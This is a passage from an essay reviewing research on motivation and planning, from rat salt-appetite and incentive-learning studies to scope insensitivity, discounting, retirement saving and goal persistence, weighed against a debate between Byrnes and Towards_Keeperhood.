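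The effect also occurs in the other direction. *Animal emotion* describes a study in which Bernard Balleine trained rats that had plenty of food, then tested them hungry. They pressed the lever no more than rats that were still well fed, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, replicated the finding for a shift from hunger to fullness, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice. Burton and Balleine's 2022 review, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, adds sexual rewards, warmth, drug states and foods that experimenters have paired with illness. In each case, the animal's actions reflect the new value only after it has experienced the outcome again.

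This looks like good evidence for Byrnes, because the rats can predict what the lever will bring, but the prediction doesn't guide them properly until experience has given the outcome a value in their current state. Another explanation is that a rat that has never tasted the solution when it wasn't thirsty may not believe that the solution will be less enjoyable now. In that case the rat hasn't made the judgement at all, so the experiment doesn't test whether the judgement would move it. Nagel's saver can learn about old age from other people, but a rat can't be told that sugar water is less enjoyable when it isn't thirsty. The experiments show that rats have trouble working out a new value, but not what a person would do once she had worked it out.

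### A disgusting lever becomes attractive

In at least one experiment, rats responded to a new value without tasting anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that ran into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and the rats then received a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. A second lever came before a sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

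After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in this state, and such strong salt had always disgusted them. The next day, the salt lever came out with no salt after it, and the first time it appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever partly repelled them again.

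Temporal-difference learning can't explain this by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that strong salt used to bring a reward of −10 and that training had moved the lever's value to −10 too. The rule changes this value only when the rat meets the lever again and something follows. If salt now brings +10 and the learning rate is 0.5, one tasting raises the lever's value to 0 and a second raises it to 5. The rats should therefore have avoided the lever at first and approached it only after two tastings, but they approached it before the first. A stored average of past reward can't fully explain this behaviour. Something in the brain must have combined what the lever predicted with what the body now needed.

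Robinson and Berridge describe the combination with a formula from an earlier paper, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, it is:

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is how attractive the cue is now, r is the value learned in the past, and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. The last term is the discounted value of what comes next, which we can set to 0. In the state the rats trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2 and salt deprivation raises κ to 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6 and the cue's value rises to +2.6. To produce the reversal, κ has to grow for the salt lever but not for the other two, and the formula doesn't explain why it would. Robinson and Berridge think the lever brings back a memory of saltiness itself, and that the brain gives this sensation a new value in the new state.

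The rats weren't acting on a judgement about how to get salt, though. Even in training, the salt had arrived whether or not they touched the lever, so gnawing it didn't help them get any. Their motivation changed immediately and the change depended on a prediction, but it didn't produce a sensible plan.

### Why salt needs no tasting

Dickinson and Balleine argue in *Motivational control of goal directed action* that cues can motivate an animal in a new bodily state without further experience, but that the animal has to learn what an action's outcome is worth in that state, a process called incentive learning. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from spurring rats to work for a reward. They concluded that incentive learning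 depends on dopamine in a different way.

Byrnes proposes an explanation for both results in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. He thinks the brain has many narrow predictors alongside the value function, each of which anticipates a bodily response such as salivation or nausea. They send their predictions to the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an inborn circuit makes the expectation of salt motivating when the body lacks sodium. A thought of salt can therefore get positive valence even though the value function has learned to give it a negative one. No such circuit helped the rats in the thirst experiments. Their brains held both the information that they needed less to drink and the information that the lever would bring a drink, but in different systems.

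He suspects that timing matters because the narrow predictors cover only the next few seconds. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt came as soon as it retracted. In the lever-pressing studies, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a food or drink dispenser and push open a flap. Balleine noticed that rats he had trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap, as if they lost interest just before reaching the food.

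Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The plan had appealed to him while the watermelon was far away, even though he had already developed an aversion to it.

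In another salt experiment, the need for salt made rats work but didn't direct them to the action that would get it. Byrnes describes a simplified version in which rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door, and the salt door opened by itself. The experimenters then made all the rats salt-deprived, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. Salt deprivation affected how much the rats pressed, but the two groups pressed equally, even though the lever had never brought salt to one of them. Byrnes thinks that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that this boosted whatever they thought of doing.

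It isn't clear how far the salt results generalise. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to a salty taste according to the body's need, but notes that salt may be the only food that can change from a punishment to a reward in this way. Byrnes grants that the rats could have learned something relevant earlier in life, if they were ever slightly short of sodium and found a little salt in their feed. Even if he is right about the inborn circuit, evolution is unlikely to have provided one for chestnut forests, so the breeder's estimate that gene insertion is better would have to motivate her in some other way. The salt experiment does rule out the argument that her values can't change until she has experienced new rewards.

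Repetition can also keep an animal working when the outcome no longer matters to it. After enough training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, holds that such habits involve little emotion because the situation triggers the response directly. Byrnes would say that the action itself has acquired valence. On either account, a breeder who has measured cankers every morning for twenty years might continue after her programme became pointless. Habit could explain much of her persistence, but it wouldn't help her notice that she should change methods.

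### People who can reason but rarely start

In humans, damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and select actions, can almost abolish spontaneous activity. In the 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described such patients, who could reason when someone gave them a problem but started little on their own. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois later called the condition *auto-activation deficit*. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes patients who stay in the same place all day, silent and taking no initiative, until prompting partly and temporarily restores their activity.

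Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied a patient with profound apathy after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. The patient was insensitive to reward on two eye-movement decision tasks, and dopaminergic treatment reversed this. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe another patient whose cognition and motivation recovered separately.

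These cases fit the valence view fairly well. The patients could answer questions about a problem but had trouble taking it up alone, which suggests that an accurate world model and intact reasoning are not enough to keep someone working. Decades of work on chestnuts would require starting work unprompted thousands of times, and someone with this condition would probably manage that very few times.

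But the damage may not affect valence itself. *Exploration Deficits* distinguishes failing to value things from failing to act on that value, and treats auto-activation deficit as an extreme form of the second. The researchers put people with a form of frontotemporal dementia in a room with their favourite food, drinks, music and magazines. The patients explored it less than expected, and either failure could explain this. Adam and colleagues' patient was insensitive to reward, which suggests a problem with valuation, but this was a single, very rare case.

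Someone who can't plan may also do nothing about a goal, however much she wants it. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, Levy and Dubois distinguish auto-activation deficit from emotional and cognitive forms of apathy, and tentatively link each to different circuits. They associate the cognitive form with the outer parts of the frontal lobes, which are important for planning. Inactivity alone is therefore weak evidence that valence is missing.

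The effect of prompting is harder for Byrnes to explain. A patient who barely responds to reward should barely respond to approval either, so the motivation probably doesn't come from wanting to please the person who makes the request. Perhaps the request supplies a thought that the patient couldn't produce alone, and the little valence that remains is then enough for the patient to act. Or some actions may not need valence. Carruthers thinks that fear and pain set off movements independently of their valence. These cases also don't show how people select plans, since whoever prompts the patient has already chosen the task.

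### Elliot and the four decks

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who did start things but chose badly. A tumour and the surgery to remove it had damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he lost his job, went bankrupt after a bad business venture, and seemed to feel little about any of it. In the laboratory he could list many ways to handle a situation and say what each would lead to, but after one such session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

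Damasio explained cases like this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links facts about a situation to the bodily changes that came with it, such as those of fear or excitement. In a similar situation, the link brings back the same type of emotion, often without repeating the bodily changes. These links play much the same role as Byrnes's value function. Without them, a person could predict the results of every option but have no basis for ranking the options.

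Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis with the *Iowa gambling task*, in which players draw cards from four decks. In the usual version, each card from decks A and B pays $100, but every ten cards carry $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Each card from decks C and D pays only $50, but every ten cards carry $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* notes that A and C bring losses on five cards in ten, while B and D bring a loss on only one. A player who goes by how often a deck feels good could therefore easily prefer B, even though it loses money overall.

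In the Iowa group's studies, healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. The group reported in 1997 that healthy players made good choices before they could explain the best strategy, and that patients kept choosing badly even after they knew which strategy was right. The finding about patients bears more directly on Hume's question because, if it is correct, those patients had made the right judgement and it didn't move them.

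In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players. They thought the Iowa group had underestimated what players knew because its questions were too open-ended. Their more detailed questionnaire, described in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, asked players to rate each deck, give their reasons, and estimate the deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. They found that players who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so an unconscious feeling need not have guided them.

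Their result weakens the case that feeling comes before knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge can guide choices without valence, because healthy players who know that D pays better also want the money. It also doesn't explain why the patients ignored what they knew. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reviews further objections, including that emotions may follow choices instead of causing them and that healthy people vary widely in how they play. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that other kinds of evidence support it. The review adds that critics often assume somatic markers have to be unconscious or replace reasoning, which Damasio doesn't claim.

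The patients may also have had trouble unlearning. Decks A and B pay large rewards before their heavy losses arrive, so a player who starts out liking them has to change her mind. Rolls thinks the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area damaged in these patients, helps people quickly reverse what they have learned about rewards. If trouble unlearning was the main problem, the patients' choices show how an old preference can outlast a correct belief, but not how people choose when they have no preference to overcome.

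In Towards_Keeperhood's account, valence keeps people working, and they choose their plans using expected-utility estimates. This does not easily explain these patients, who were willing to play but had trouble choosing. In humans, then, learned value probably affects which option someone takes as well as whether she keeps going. Still, Rolls argues that reasoning can give people goals different from the ones their emotions favour. Such a goal might need valence to motivate the person, but she would have reached it by reasoning.

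The gambling task also differs from the breeder's decision because players learn about the decks through repeated wins and losses, while she has to choose a method whose results she has never experienced. In a closer comparison, players would see the total for ten cards from each deck before they drew any. If patients with ventromedial damage then chose C or D, an explicit estimate could evidently guide a choice without the usual learned feelings. If they understood the totals and still preferred A or B, with no earlier winnings to mislead them, that would be much stronger evidence that a judgement about what is best needs valence to guide a choice.

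## How people weigh and choose distant outcomes

Economists and psychologists have studied choices about outcomes that people can't learn about from experience by asking what they would pay for things they will never see. They vary the size of the outcome to find out whether the amount people offer changes with it. Someone who works from an explicit estimate should usually offer more for a much larger benefit, while someone who goes by how the outcome feels may offer nearly the same amount.

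### Birds in oil ponds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their claim for damages on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm, so it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the answers were meaningful. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported one of the best-known tests of scope insensitivity.

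Researchers gave a questionnaire to about 1,200 adults in two shopping malls in Georgia. Participants read that migrating waterfowl die in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States. They then wrote down the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds. Each person saw only one of three figures for the number of birds the nets would save.

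| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, as the form put it | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold and the mean offer rose by a tenth, so the amount offered per bird fell by a factor of about 90. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

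The answers varied so much that the study could have missed a modest increase. Based on the spread within each group, the true difference between the largest and smallest versions could plausibly be anywhere from −$21 to +$37. But even a $37 rise would be very small for a hundredfold increase in the number of birds.

Someone who calculated carefully wouldn't pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds either. A household that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000. Some people may also care about the flyway's population as a whole, which any of the three losses would barely reduce. And although the form gave the size of that population, each person saw only one of the three versions, so nobody could compare saving 2,000 birds with saving 200,000. These reasons could justify a price that rises slowly, but it is harder to see how they justify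 one that hardly rises at all, at least for anyone who cares about individual birds.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, mostly blames the survey. Carson, an economist who had led the State of Alaska's study of the spill's damage, objects that people filled in the form quickly at a mall and that a few enormous offers distorted the averages. When he reanalysed the data without the highest and lowest 10 percent of offers, the rest did rise with the share of birds saved. His equation gives about $47 for saving almost none of the flyway's birds and about $64 for saving 2 percent of them.

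David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50. Carson also fitted an equation to these answers, and it implies that the typical offer roughly doubles when there are a hundred times as many birds. Thinking aloud may have slowed people down and helped them take the number into account, but we can't conclude much from such small groups.

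Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger benefit. This is strong evidence against the claim that people ignore scope, but weaker evidence that they weigh it properly, because even a small increase passes the test if it is reliable. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only the direction of the difference unless one adds strong assumptions about what people want. But a choice such as the one between a sure rescue and a gamble on a thousand lives depends on the size of the difference.

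People respond to quantity much more reliably when they see several quantities together. Carson describes a survey about Mono Lake in California in which each person valued three successive rises in the water level. People valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but the third much less, because it would topple many of the mineral towers that make the lake famous. They were evidently considering the predicted consequences, not just paying more for more water. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, found a related effect in donations. When people saw two appeals side by side, the cause they ranked as more important seemed more beneficial to them than when they saw it alone.

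In Byrnes's cycle, an agent considers plans one at a time, just as the people in the mall each considered only one number of birds. If the breeder asks herself whether a million acres of forest would be good, she may well feel the same warm response she would feel for a thousand. She is more likely to notice the difference if she writes both figures on one page.

### One panda or four

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), explained scope insensitivity by distinguishing two ways people value things. In *valuation by feeling*, people consult their emotional response to the thing. In *valuation by calculation*, they apply a rule that takes its size or number into account. When people value by feeling, value rises sharply from nothing to something but only slightly with further increases, so a graph of value against quantity looks almost like a single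 step. When they calculate, the graph is closer to a straight line.

A simple formula can represent both:

V = A × S^(1 − α)

In the formula V = A^α × S^(1−α), V is the value someone places on a thing, A is how strongly it affects them, S is its size or number, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much they rely on feeling. If α is 0.9, four of something are worth 4^0.1, or about 1.15, times as much as one, compared with 4^0.9, or about 3.5, times as much if α is 0.1.

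Hsee and Rottenstreich ask how long someone who would work three hours for $30 would work for $60. They expected the answer to depend on the kind of payment. In one study, the payment's value affected people's answers less when it was music books, which tend to arouse feeling, than when it was cash. In another, people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their emotional reactions, then said what they would pay for five or ten Madonna CDs. The arithmetic group offered considerably more for ten than for five, but the other group didn't.

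In the panda study, students read that a team had found either one panda or four in a remote part of Asia and wanted money to save them. The page showed each panda as either a dot or an appealing picture. Students said they would give considerably more for four pandas than for one when they saw dots, but the number made little difference when they saw pictures.

This comes close to a direct test of the two accounts, because a picture doesn't change how many pandas the money would save. If donors give according to the good they estimate their money would do, they should give more for four pandas than for one, by about the same factor whether the pandas appear as photographs or dots. If they go by valence, the format should matter, since a photograph makes the concept of a panda much more active than a dot does. Byrnes's formula, in which a concept contributes its weight times its activation,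 can reproduce the result. If "saving a panda" has a weight of 20, and one photograph raises its activation to 0.9 while four raise it to 0.95, the concept might contribute 18 for one panda and 19 for four.

The responses to dots are harder to fit into a simple version of that formula. Something in the donor's mind must have registered the number and adjusted the offer, as Towards_Keeperhood's explicit estimate would. Byrnes could reply that the thought generator formed a richer concept, such as "saving four times as many", with its own valence. Either way, the same kind of person can value the same outcome by two methods, and a small change in presentation can determine which they use. The study doesn't show that calculation works without valence, because the people who saw dots still had to care about pandas to offer anything.

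FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to replicate these studies, with a mixed outcome. Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated the comparison between music books and cash. They found the predicted effect, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2 percent in the original. The panda study bears most closely on this dispute, but the atlas lists no replication of it, so its result is one of the less secure ones.

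Later work suggests why feeling handles quantity poorly. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* presents six studies supporting the idea that feelings mainly rank options and don't measure how far apart they are. If that is right, it creates a problem for choices under uncertainty, because an agent can multiply a number by a probability, as Pollock pointed out, but can't do this with a rank. The breeder may feel sure that a restored forest is better than a published paper and still have no sense of whether a 10 percent chance of the forest is better than a guaranteed paper.

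Probability may have too little effect on feeling. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance, both close to the expected loss. For a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. The thought of the shock may have been nearly as active in both cases. If so, activation would fail to match probability for outcomes that people feel strongly about.

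Long-term planning probably favours feeling too, because people often do it from memory. Rottenstreich, Sood and Brenner (2007), in *Feeling and Thinking in Memory-Based versus Stimulus-Based Choices*, argue that people rely more on feeling when they choose between options they have to remember than between options in front of them, because holding the options in mind uses up capacity they would need for deliberate thought. Someone who plans her career while walking the dog has to remember her options in this way. Towards_Keeperhood's stored estimates would reduce the load, but few people remember such numbers, and writing the options down would also reduce it.

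### Imagining the future

If vivid thoughts have more valence, imagining the future should make people more patient. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel tested this in *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting* (2010). *Episodic future thinking* means imagining a particular event in one's own future, rather than knowing in general that one will be older or have rent to pay.

In one experiment, 30 people chose repeatedly between €20 now and a larger sum later. Each had already named some events they had planned for the coming months, such as a holiday. In some of the choices, the screen also showed the name of an event planned for around the day the later sum would arrive. People chose the later sum more often when they saw an event name, even though the sum and the delay were the same.

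Psychologists often describe such choices with the equation

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k measures impatience. As an illustration, take €40 in 90 days. If k is 0.02, the offer is worth 40/2.8, or about €14, and the person takes the €20 now. If the label lowers k to 0.01, the offer is worth 40/1.9, or about €21, and she waits. Peters and Büchel also scanned the participants' brains. The labels had the largest effect on people in whom activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in choice, became more closely linked with activity in the hippocampus, which people need for remembering and imagining events.

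The finding that imagining future events makes people more patient has held up fairly well. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (2022), Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. This means the average person who has imagined a future event is more patient than about two-thirds of those who haven't. The effect remained when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and it was larger when the imagined events were vivid, pleasant, and related to the choice.

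The result for pleasant events favours valence. Someone who calculates has at least as good a reason to want money on the day of a large dental bill as on the first day of a holiday. Yet the holiday is the better cue, presumably because thinking of it feels good and some of that feeling transfers to the money. The cue may also work partly by reminding people of a use for the money that they had left out of their calculation. This is compatible with explicit estimates and would explain why events related to the choice have a larger effect. But these experiments mostly concern modest sums over days or months, and an experimenter supplies the cue each time, so they don't show that people spontaneously rely on such imagining during a thirty-year project.

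Patients with amnesia show that people can value the future without imagining it. After a brain injury in a motorcycle accident at age 30, a man known as K.C. couldn't recall any event from his own life or imagine one in his future. In *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel* (2012), Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues gave him choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Like other people, K.C. valued money less the longer he would have to wait for it, and his patience and consistency were within the normal range. The team later found ordinary discounting in other people with amnesia.

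This counts against any version of the valence view that requires people to picture a future reward, but not against Byrnes's version, in which things can acquire value of their own through experience. K.C. had used money for years before the accident, so the thought "eighty dollars" could have kept its appeal even though he couldn't picture himself spending it. His case doesn't fit Towards_Keeperhood's account particularly well either, because he couldn't explain why he chose the larger, later sums, and someone who had worked out that waiting was the better plan would normally be able to say so.

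It is less clear whether such patients benefit from cues about their personal future. In a 2015 study, Kwan and colleagues reported that cues made some people with amnesia more patient despite their trouble imagining events. In the same year, Daniela Palombo, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie found that imagining how they would spend the money made healthy people more patient but did not have this effect on patients with damage to the hippocampus and the area around it. The patients in the two studies had different injuries, and the groups were very small.

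K.C. also faced an easier problem than the breeder does. The experimenters had set out both options, including the sums and dates, so he only had to pick one. When people asked him what he would do the next day, his mind was blank. He could therefore prefer a better future when someone described it to him, but he couldn't have come up with a breeding programme. In this he resembles the patients who could solve problems but rarely took one up.

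### Saving for old age

Outside the laboratory, retirement is probably the most common distant goal that requires arithmetic. Someone who saves $100 a month and earns 5 percent a year after inflation has about $41,000 after 20 years and about $153,000 after 40. The balance grows far more in the second 20 years because the earlier savings keep earning returns. People are unlikely to feel this difference without calculating it.

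Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell added questions about planning to the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans over 50. In *Financial Literacy and Planning* (2011), they reported that fewer than a third of respondents had ever tried to calculate how much they needed to save for retirement, and many of those who tried didn't arrive at a plan. Only about half of all respondents could correctly answer two simple questions about interest and inflation.

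These people had already finished most of their working lives, so explicit estimates don't seem to guide even the long-term choices that matter most to many households. But Towards_Keeperhood's claim is about the most capable agents, and the minority who do calculate fit it better. In *Baby Boomer Retirement Security* (2007), Lusardi and Mitchell found that planners approached retirement with much more wealth than non-planners.

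But wealth may also cause planning. A person with $300,000 has more to gain from planning than someone who can't save anything. Lusardi and Mitchell tried to separate the two directions with instrumental variables, a statistical method that here requires an outside influence on planning that should affect wealth only through planning. Their estimates suggested that planning does increase wealth. The method depends on that assumption, and it is hard to rule out traits that produce both. Someone who is patient and comfortable with numbers might plan more and also save more, even if her planning didn't affect her saving.

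*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011) reports an experiment in which Hal Hershfield and his colleagues tried to influence people's feelings about the future rather than their calculations. Participants looked into a virtual-reality mirror, where some saw their present selves and others saw themselves at about 70. Everyone then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who saw their older selves put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for the rest. The older face gave no information about interest rates or the cost of living, so its effect is what one would expect if saving depends on how strongly a person responds to the thought of being old.

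The money was imaginary and participants made the choice minutes after looking in the mirror, so the experiment is better evidence of a momentary preference than of how people save over decades. Looking in the mirror also didn't help anyone work out whether $172 was enough. A woman who feels close to her older self might save too little for forty years without feeling guilty, and she would find the mistake by doing the arithmetic.

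Much actual saving seems to involve neither process. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically but let them opt out. About 86 percent took part, a far higher share than among employees who had to sign up. Many also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked. These employees will have more money in old age because they didn't opt out. Such behaviour can't count as evidence for either view, and it is a reason not to infer foresight from a good result.

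### What other people reward

Byrnes thinks most of the motivation for long-term work comes from social approval. Charitable giving is a way to test part of this claim, because donors usually get approval immediately, while the benefits occur far away, where donors don't see them.

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door near Chicago for *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Some households found a flyer on the door the day before, announcing the time of the visit. This reduced the share who opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. Many small donors seem to have given to avoid the discomfort of saying no. Larger gifts fell less, and more than half of all giving remained even though people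 could easily opt out, so approval, or the fear of disapproval, explains much, but far from all, of this behaviour.

If approval is the reward, donors should learn to do what other people can see and praise. In *An Evolutionary Explanation for Ineffective Altruism* (2020), Bethany Burum, Martin Nowak and Moshe Hoffman use this idea to explain why people give billions of dollars a year but take little interest in how much good the money does. Onlookers can easily see that someone gave, but not whether the gift saved one life or ten. They therefore don't base their praise on the number of lives saved, and donors have little to gain socially from finding it out.

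Their experiments compared this explanation with the idea that people can't handle the numbers or the emotions. People paid more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families than when giving to strangers, so they could evidently take it into account when they had a reason to care about it. When other participants judged donors, their approval depended little on how effective the gift was.

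This supports Byrnes's view of where the motivation comes from, but it also fits Towards_Keeperhood's point that approval doesn't determine which project a person chooses. If the breeder's friends know nothing about genetics, they will admire her as much for a method with a 2 percent chance of success as for one with a 20 percent chance.

The same findings suggest a second cause of the result with the birds. People in the mall may have offered $25 because that seemed like what a decent person would give, regardless of the number of birds. Offers would stay the same whether people had a weak emotional response to quantity or lacked a social reward for attending to it. The Georgia survey can't separate these two causes, but the contrast between strangers and family in the experiments by Burum and her colleagues suggests that an inability to respond to quantity isn't the whole explanation.

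Some donors do respond to evidence of impact. For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood worked with the charity Freedom from Hunger, which mailed two versions of an appeal to previous donors. Both told the story of one woman the charity had helped, but one replaced part of the story with scientific evidence that the programme worked. They found no overall difference in giving, but people who had previously given large amounts gave more when they saw the evidence, while those who had given small amounts gave less.

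Karlan and Wood suggest that the larger donors cared more about what their money would achieve, and that the evidence interfered with the smaller donors' emotional response. The two groups could also differ in other ways, such as education or wealth. Still, the pattern makes it misleading to ask how people in general choose, because the average effect can be zero when one group uses explicit evidence and another is put off by it.

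Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene found that many people will act on both feeling and calculation at once. In *Boosting the Impact of Charitable Giving with Donation Bundling and Micromatching* (2023), they let donors divide a gift between a favourite charity and one that experts considered highly effective. Many split the money, including people who would have given everything to their favourite if they had needed to pick one. Feeling responds weakly to amount, so a donor gets most of the satisfaction of supporting a beloved cause from the first half of the gift. This scope insensitivity makes feeling a poor guide to large stakes, but here it leaves the donor free to use the other half for something she judges more useful.

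None of this shows that a wish for approval drives people who choose by impact. Byrnes says earning to give grew because a community admires it, and such a community could reward effectiveness even though ordinary onlookers don't. But the community would first have to learn to recognise effectiveness, and someone in it has to estimate impact.

### What keeps people at it

In *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* (2017), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach asked people about their New Year's resolutions, such as exercising more or saving money. People had mostly chosen these goals for delayed benefits like better health. But how much they enjoyed the activity predicted whether they were still keeping the resolution some time later, and the importance of the delayed benefit did not. The same was true of how much time people spent studying and exercising.

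People in this study seem to have chosen goals for their delayed benefits and persisted because they enjoyed the activity. That matches the division that Byrnes and Towards_Keeperhood had nearly agreed on. However, people who expect to keep exercising may report enjoying it more. Everyone in the study also valued the delayed benefit enough to make the resolution, so how much they valued it may have varied too little to predict persistence, even if nobody would have acted without that benefit.

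In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025), Woolley, Laura Giurge and Fishbach followed resolutions for a year, longer than in the earlier research, and included people in China as well as the United States. Again, people who found the pursuit itself rewarding were more likely to stick with it, and the usefulness of the goal predicted this less well. A year is much closer than a gym session to the timescale of a career, but it is still well short of thirty years.

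Enjoyment differs from approval, which causes some difficulty for Byrnes. His rule requires the work to bring a primary reward within about a second or to serve a result the person has in mind. A runner's enjoyment of the run itself satisfies this rule without anyone's admiration. Byrnes could argue that she enjoys it partly because she is proud to be a runner, but the studies don't measure how much of her enjoyment comes from that pride.

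A better comparison would vary whether other people know. Benjamin Harkin and colleagues combined 138 experiments in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016). Encouraging people to track their progress made them more likely to reach their goals, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect was larger when people reported their results or made them public, as Byrnes would predict. It was also larger when they physically recorded the results, which fits Carruthers's suggestion that progress toward a goal can itself be rewarding.

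Approval can also reduce effort if it comes before the work is done. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues asked law students about their intentions to study. An experimenter read and acknowledged some students' answers and ignored those of others. Among students strongly committed to becoming lawyers, those whose answers were acknowledged then spent less time working on legal cases. Gollwitzer thinks the recognition made them feel they were already on their way to being lawyers. The experiments were small, but they point to a risk in relying on self-image. If telling people about her plans already lets the breeder enjoy being someone who saves the chestnut, she has one less reason to measure cankers.

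Persistence is also harmful when the plan is wrong. Eleanor Holton and colleagues, in *Goal Commitment Is Supported by vmPFC Through Selective Attention* (2024), had people work toward a goal over many steps while other goals became more or less attractive. At each step they could continue or give up their progress and switch. People tended to stay with a goal for too long. While pursuing it, they remained alert to changes in its value but became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives.

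The team gave the same task to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Elliot's tumour had damaged. These patients were less committed to their current goal, and they did better on the task because they switched more readily. Elliot's life suggests that such damage does serious harm in other ways. In healthy people, the process that keeps a goal attractive seems to work partly by reducing attention to other options. The breeder may keep noticing every improvement in her crosses while hardly noticing that gene insertion has become more promising. Her enthusiasm for the forest won't correct this, so she would need to stop from time to time to compare the two.

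## How search and learned evaluation share the work of planning

To compare chestnut crosses with gene insertion, the breeder has to look ahead along both plans and judge the outcomes she foresees. Byrnes and Towards_Keeperhood both describe agents that do this. But an agent might need only crude judgment if it looks far ahead, or hardly any lookahead if its judgment is excellent. Psychologists have tried to measure how much people rely on each. AI researchers can measure this more directly in a game-playing program, by switching off its search and seeing how much worse it plays.

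### The two-step task

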